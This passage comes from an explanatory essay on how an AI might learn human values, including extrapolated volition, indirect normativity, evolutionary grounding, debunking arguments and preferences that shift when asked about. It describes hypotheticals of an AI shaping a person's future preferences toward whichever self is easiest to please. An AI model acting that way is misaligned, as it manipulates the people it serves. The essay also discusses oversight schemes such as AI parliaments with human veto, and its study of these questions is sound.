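Three measures indicate how much to trust such a prediction. "Spread" is how unpredictable the person's wish is. "Muddle" is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when the woman regrets the cake if the assistant buys it and complains if it doesn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to her as she is now, ranging from a wish she would readily agree with to one she would find incomprehensible.

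Yudkowsky thinks an AI should give less weight to its predictions of what people would want the further it extrapolates, and that the weight should fall much faster for "do this" than for "don't do that". For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop people from destroying it. He also thinks that if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down or call a programmer instead of guessing.

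He revised the proposal within two days of writing it. In the revised version, extrapolated volition is only a first step, used to work out what sort of AI or institution people would want in its place if they were better informed.

### A definition that nobody has to run

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tries to define a goal of this kind precisely. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for telling an AI how to find its values instead of telling it what they are. In Christiano's version, brain scans identify a mathematical model of a particular person. The definition places this model in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power and plenty of time to think. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever quantity the modelled person eventually settles on.

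The AI can reason about the likely result of this process instead of running it, as a participant in the online discussion *formalizing value extrapolation* pointed out. For example, we don't need to simulate a decent person thinking for centuries to be fairly confident that they would not ask for everyone to be tortured.

Readers worried about what the process would do to the person inside it. One compared it to kidnapping someone and keeping them in a box for life to get an answer to a moral question, which might drive them mad or make them answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power could create pleasant surroundings and good company. But he acknowledged that the person would soon realise their situation was hypothetical. This might change their views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter, and so change the values they passed on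 to the AI.

Another reader questioned whether an AI could reason about the result from the definition alone. Suppose the definition contained only a scrambled code computed from the brain scans and an instruction to search every possible scan for the one that matches. This definition would still pick out the same person, and we would still expect that person to reject torture. But an AI that couldn't break the code would learn nothing about the person from the definition, so it would have to study actual people, as any other predictor does.

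Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. But he didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

### Nothing to check the prediction against

Nobody can score a prediction about what the woman would want after she finished reflecting, because that version of her never responds to anything. By contrast, a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and Binz and colleagues could score Centaur by the probability it gave to each person's actual response. Even if two predictors had perfect records on everything the woman had ever done, one might conclude that on reflection she would keep to her diet for good and the other that she would abandon it.

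An exact simulation would not remove this difficulty. A powerful enough computer could calculate what the woman would say after a fully specified process of reflection, but no observation could show whether the process had revealed what she wanted or changed it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* contrasts teaching a computer ethics with teaching it to recognise breeds of dog. People can label examples of each breed for the computer even if they can't explain how they recognise them, but they don't agree that they know how to act ethically.

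Researchers could test the first few steps. The assistant could predict how the woman's order would change if she learned how much sugar was in her breakfast cereal, then tell her and see. Suppose it got 99% of such steps right. If full reflection took 100 steps, and the assistant's mistakes were independent and never corrected, it would get every step right with a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

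Even this is probably optimistic, because the later steps would concern questions that nobody has yet thought about.

The assistant could also show her its conclusion and ask whether she agrees. This is a sensible check when the predicted views are close to her current ones, although she might agree only because the prediction was flattering. It works badly when they are far apart. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He then imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would have been horrified by the end of slavery, and even most abolitionists would have been horrified by marriages between black and white people. A judge's horror might mean that the prediction had gone wrong, or that people had become better than the judge. Yudkowsky left open whether a judge would be needed.

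### The same thoughts in a different order

Suppose the woman's commitment to her diet is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and she is going to read two things. One is a memoir by someone who regrets years of dieting. It lowers her commitment by 3 if her commitment is 5 or less when she reads it; otherwise, she dismisses it as an excuse. The other is a doctor's letter about diabetes in her family. It raises her commitment by 3 if her commitment is 5 or more when she reads it; otherwise, she dismisses it as scaremongering.

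If she reads the memoir first, her commitment falls to 2 and the letter then has no effect. If she reads the letter first, it ends at 8. She has the same information in both cases, and neither result is obviously a mistake.

The order in which an ideal reasoner sees evidence about a fact doesn't affect their conclusion, because they multiply the odds by the strength of each piece of evidence, and multiplication gives the same answer in any order. But it isn't clear that someone who changes what they care about is weighing evidence about a fact.

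Yudkowsky recognised that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He didn't mind, as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That is reasonable if all the endpoints are good, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should plan for the woman at 2 or the woman at 8. The assistant could ask her which order of reading she would prefer, but her answer might depend on what she had already read. Someone would have to choose the order for her, which requires a normative assumption.

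Predictions are safer when every reasonable order of reflection leads to the same conclusion. This is one reason Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act only where extrapolations converge. The woman, for example, would probably prefer not to be poisoned after nearly any path of reflection.

### Human values as evolved adaptations

Roger Dearnaley wrote *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* partly because nobody knows whether Yudkowsky's process converges, or on what. He instead defines human values as people's evolved adaptations about outcomes. These include a liking for flowers, parks and temperatures around 75°F, as well as the compromises that allow groups to cooperate. For example, someone may want all the money in every bank in town but accept that it belongs to other people.

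The main attraction of this definition is that it gives researchers empirical questions to study, namely what people's moral intuitions are and why they evolved. An AI could investigate these without first settling what is truly right, which philosophers have debated for thousands of years.

The definition also includes a theory of error, which Dearnaley applies to AI. People tend to treat anything intelligent as a possible ally with interests of its own, which made sense when every intelligent thing they met had evolved. He argues that giving moral weight to machines built to serve people is therefore a maladaptive mistake. But contraception is also maladaptive, measured by how many descendants a person leaves, and most people who use it aren't mistaken about what they value. So knowing when instincts misfire can help locate possible errors, but it isn't enough to determine which ones people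 would want to correct.

A third advantage is that the definition doesn't require an AI to rank everything. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Dearnaley thinks human intuitions provide only a rough partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. Suppose there are four outcomes: human extinction and three ways of balancing individual freedom against social cohesion. Without ties, there are 24 ways to rank them. If people share only the intuition that extinction is the worst, 6 of the 24 remain, and an AI that used any of those 6 would be compatible with human values.

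Dearnaley concedes that evolutionary psychology is still so immature that researchers and their AIs would have to more or less solve it for humans, and probably neurology and psychology too, to fill in the details. He also concedes that the theory doesn't say what to do about the mismatch between evolved tastes and modern life. He expects an AI to ask whether it should respect people's taste for sugar, respect the tastes they would have if they had evolved for modern life, or devise a better weight-loss drug. He falls back on extrapolated volition, though perhaps only up to a certain distance. Evolution gives his proposal a starting point, but the woman's case still requires the prediction he had hoped to replace.

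One commenter objected that an AI that inferred values from evolution would tend towards tribalism, because our ancestors cared mainly about their own tribe and concern for everyone is "a late and strange development". Dearnaley's essay argues that the instinct for fairness covers every member of a society, and that global trade has made the whole species one society. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because people with the same instincts often extend fairness only to their own nation or religion, and the theory doesn't imply that they are wrong.

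The same commenter complained that people's values conflict. Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only the values that the great majority share. This makes the definition consistent, but only by leaving out the disputes that people most need help with, and probably the question of the cake too.

### When an explanation undermines a value

Learning where a value came from may also affect whether people keep it. Dale and Saad (2024) illustrate this in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

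Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the claim that natural selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was right. If so, the fact that we hold a value is no evidence that it is correct. Some versions of the argument are aimed at all moral values, and others only at particular ones, such as selfishness, the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species.

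A plan to serve the goals people would have if they knew more has to consider how they would react to learning why they have their values. Dale and Saad point out that an AI aiming at people's idealised preferences would have to predict how those people would respond to debunking arguments about the origins of their values. Dearnaley's proposal faces a similar problem, because people might give up a value after learning the explanation that the proposal uses to define it.

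An AI might also come across such an argument after training and change its values, even if the argument is bad. Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to respond too little to such arguments than too much, because a wrong response could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous AI safe.

They therefore suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks. No member could act alone, and the parliament could act only with a high level of agreement. Humans could replace members or veto decisions. As a test, they imagine three copies of GPT-4, one trained to reason as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral duties and one as a defender of common sense. The researchers would show them fabricated evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how they evolved. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person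 in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person didn't exist. If the vote had to be unanimous, the parliament would pass the test as long as one member voted against the killing.

If each member had a 10% chance of accepting a bad argument, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three would accept it would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But copies of one model share most of their training. If the model would accept 5% of bad arguments whatever role it was playing, adding copies could never bring the risk below 5%. Members built by different developers might do better. Dale and Saad also acknowledge that the approach suits only decisions where waiting is safe, which excludes decisions made while driving on a motorway.

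The best reply to debunking is that a want need not be a belief about anything. The baobab pill undermines a belief because there is a fact about where baobabs grow, and the pill had no connection with it. Suppose the woman learns that she loves her sister because selection favoured helping relatives. Her love isn't a belief about some independent fact, so the explanation doesn't undermine it in the same way. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that although everything people say about what matters has a physical explanation, this takes nothing away from morality.

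This reply protects wants better than it protects claims about what is right for everyone. Dale and Saad also answer it by supposing that what is right for a person is whatever would survive that person's own informed reflection. Someone who thinks that wasting food is always wrong might drop that belief on learning how it evolved, and then the evolutionary facts would count against it after all. On this view, whether an explanation undermines a value depends on how the person would react to the explanation. The woman might go on loving her sister but disown her sweet tooth, even though natural selection helps to explain both.

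### Preferences that form in the asking

All these proposals assume that reflection would lead to a definite answer, even if nobody can find out what it is. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that people's preferences are already fully formed and only need to be discovered. They describe preferences as having layers, from passing urges through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values. On the same evening, the woman might want to eat cake, find low-calorie recipes, be someone who keeps her promises, and live a long life. Her behaviour doesn't show which layer takes priority.

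Preferences also depend on how someone asks about them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers mean the same thing. They can rank options differently when they choose between them than when they price them, and the order of questions in a survey affects the answers. After a difficult choice, people often come to like the option they picked more and the other one less. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they prefer already intervenes in their preferences.

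Systems that serve people's preferences can also change those preferences. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, altering what people saw in their feeds slightly changed the emotions they expressed in their posts. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither experiment measured lasting goals, but both suggest that a system people use every day can affect more than their next choice.

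This creates a problem even for an assistant that predicts perfectly. Suppose it can order a cake every week for a year or order none, and either choice would change the woman's tastes. The table shows how she would rate each version of the year out of 10, today and afterwards.

| Policy | Her rating today | Her rating after a year of cake | Her rating after a year without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake every week | 5 | 8 | 2 |
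| No cake | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The assistant can't find out in advance which year she would endorse, because her answer depends on its choice, and she will end up glad of whichever policy it follows. If it aimed only for the highest final rating, it would order the cakes, because they lead to an 8 rather than a 7. It would then be choosing which person she became based on who was easier to please.

Micah Carroll and colleagues have studied such cases with models in which an AI's actions can change a person's reward function. Kanwal and Tran report that Carroll's group found existing methods implicitly favour different moments in a person's life. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the preferences behind the early behaviour it learns from, while recommendation systems favour what engages people immediately. Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule that lets an AI act only if the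 result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might have. Suppose all three of the woman's selves in the table would rate a year of doing her own shopping 5. Cake then fails the test because one self rates it 2, and no cake fails because another rates it 3, so the assistant does nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend doing nothing in many real situations.

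They accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose limits on how they do so. One limit is that the person, looking back, should not reject how things went. Both policies in the table pass this test, so it must be combined with the other proposed limits, including protection against manipulation and a cap on conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. Somebody would still have to decide how much influence is too much.

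Some preferences appear to be more settled than this. Choosing an option changes how much people like it mainly when their original preference was weak or uncertain, and some abstract values persist for a long time and across many cultures. A predictor could safely treat the woman's wish to stay alive as settled, but her wishes about cake may be much less so. The assistant could ask her on Sunday morning which groceries would help with her diet, or at eleven at night what would cheer her up. Both questions are fair, but her answer to either might express a preference she didn't have until the assistant asked.
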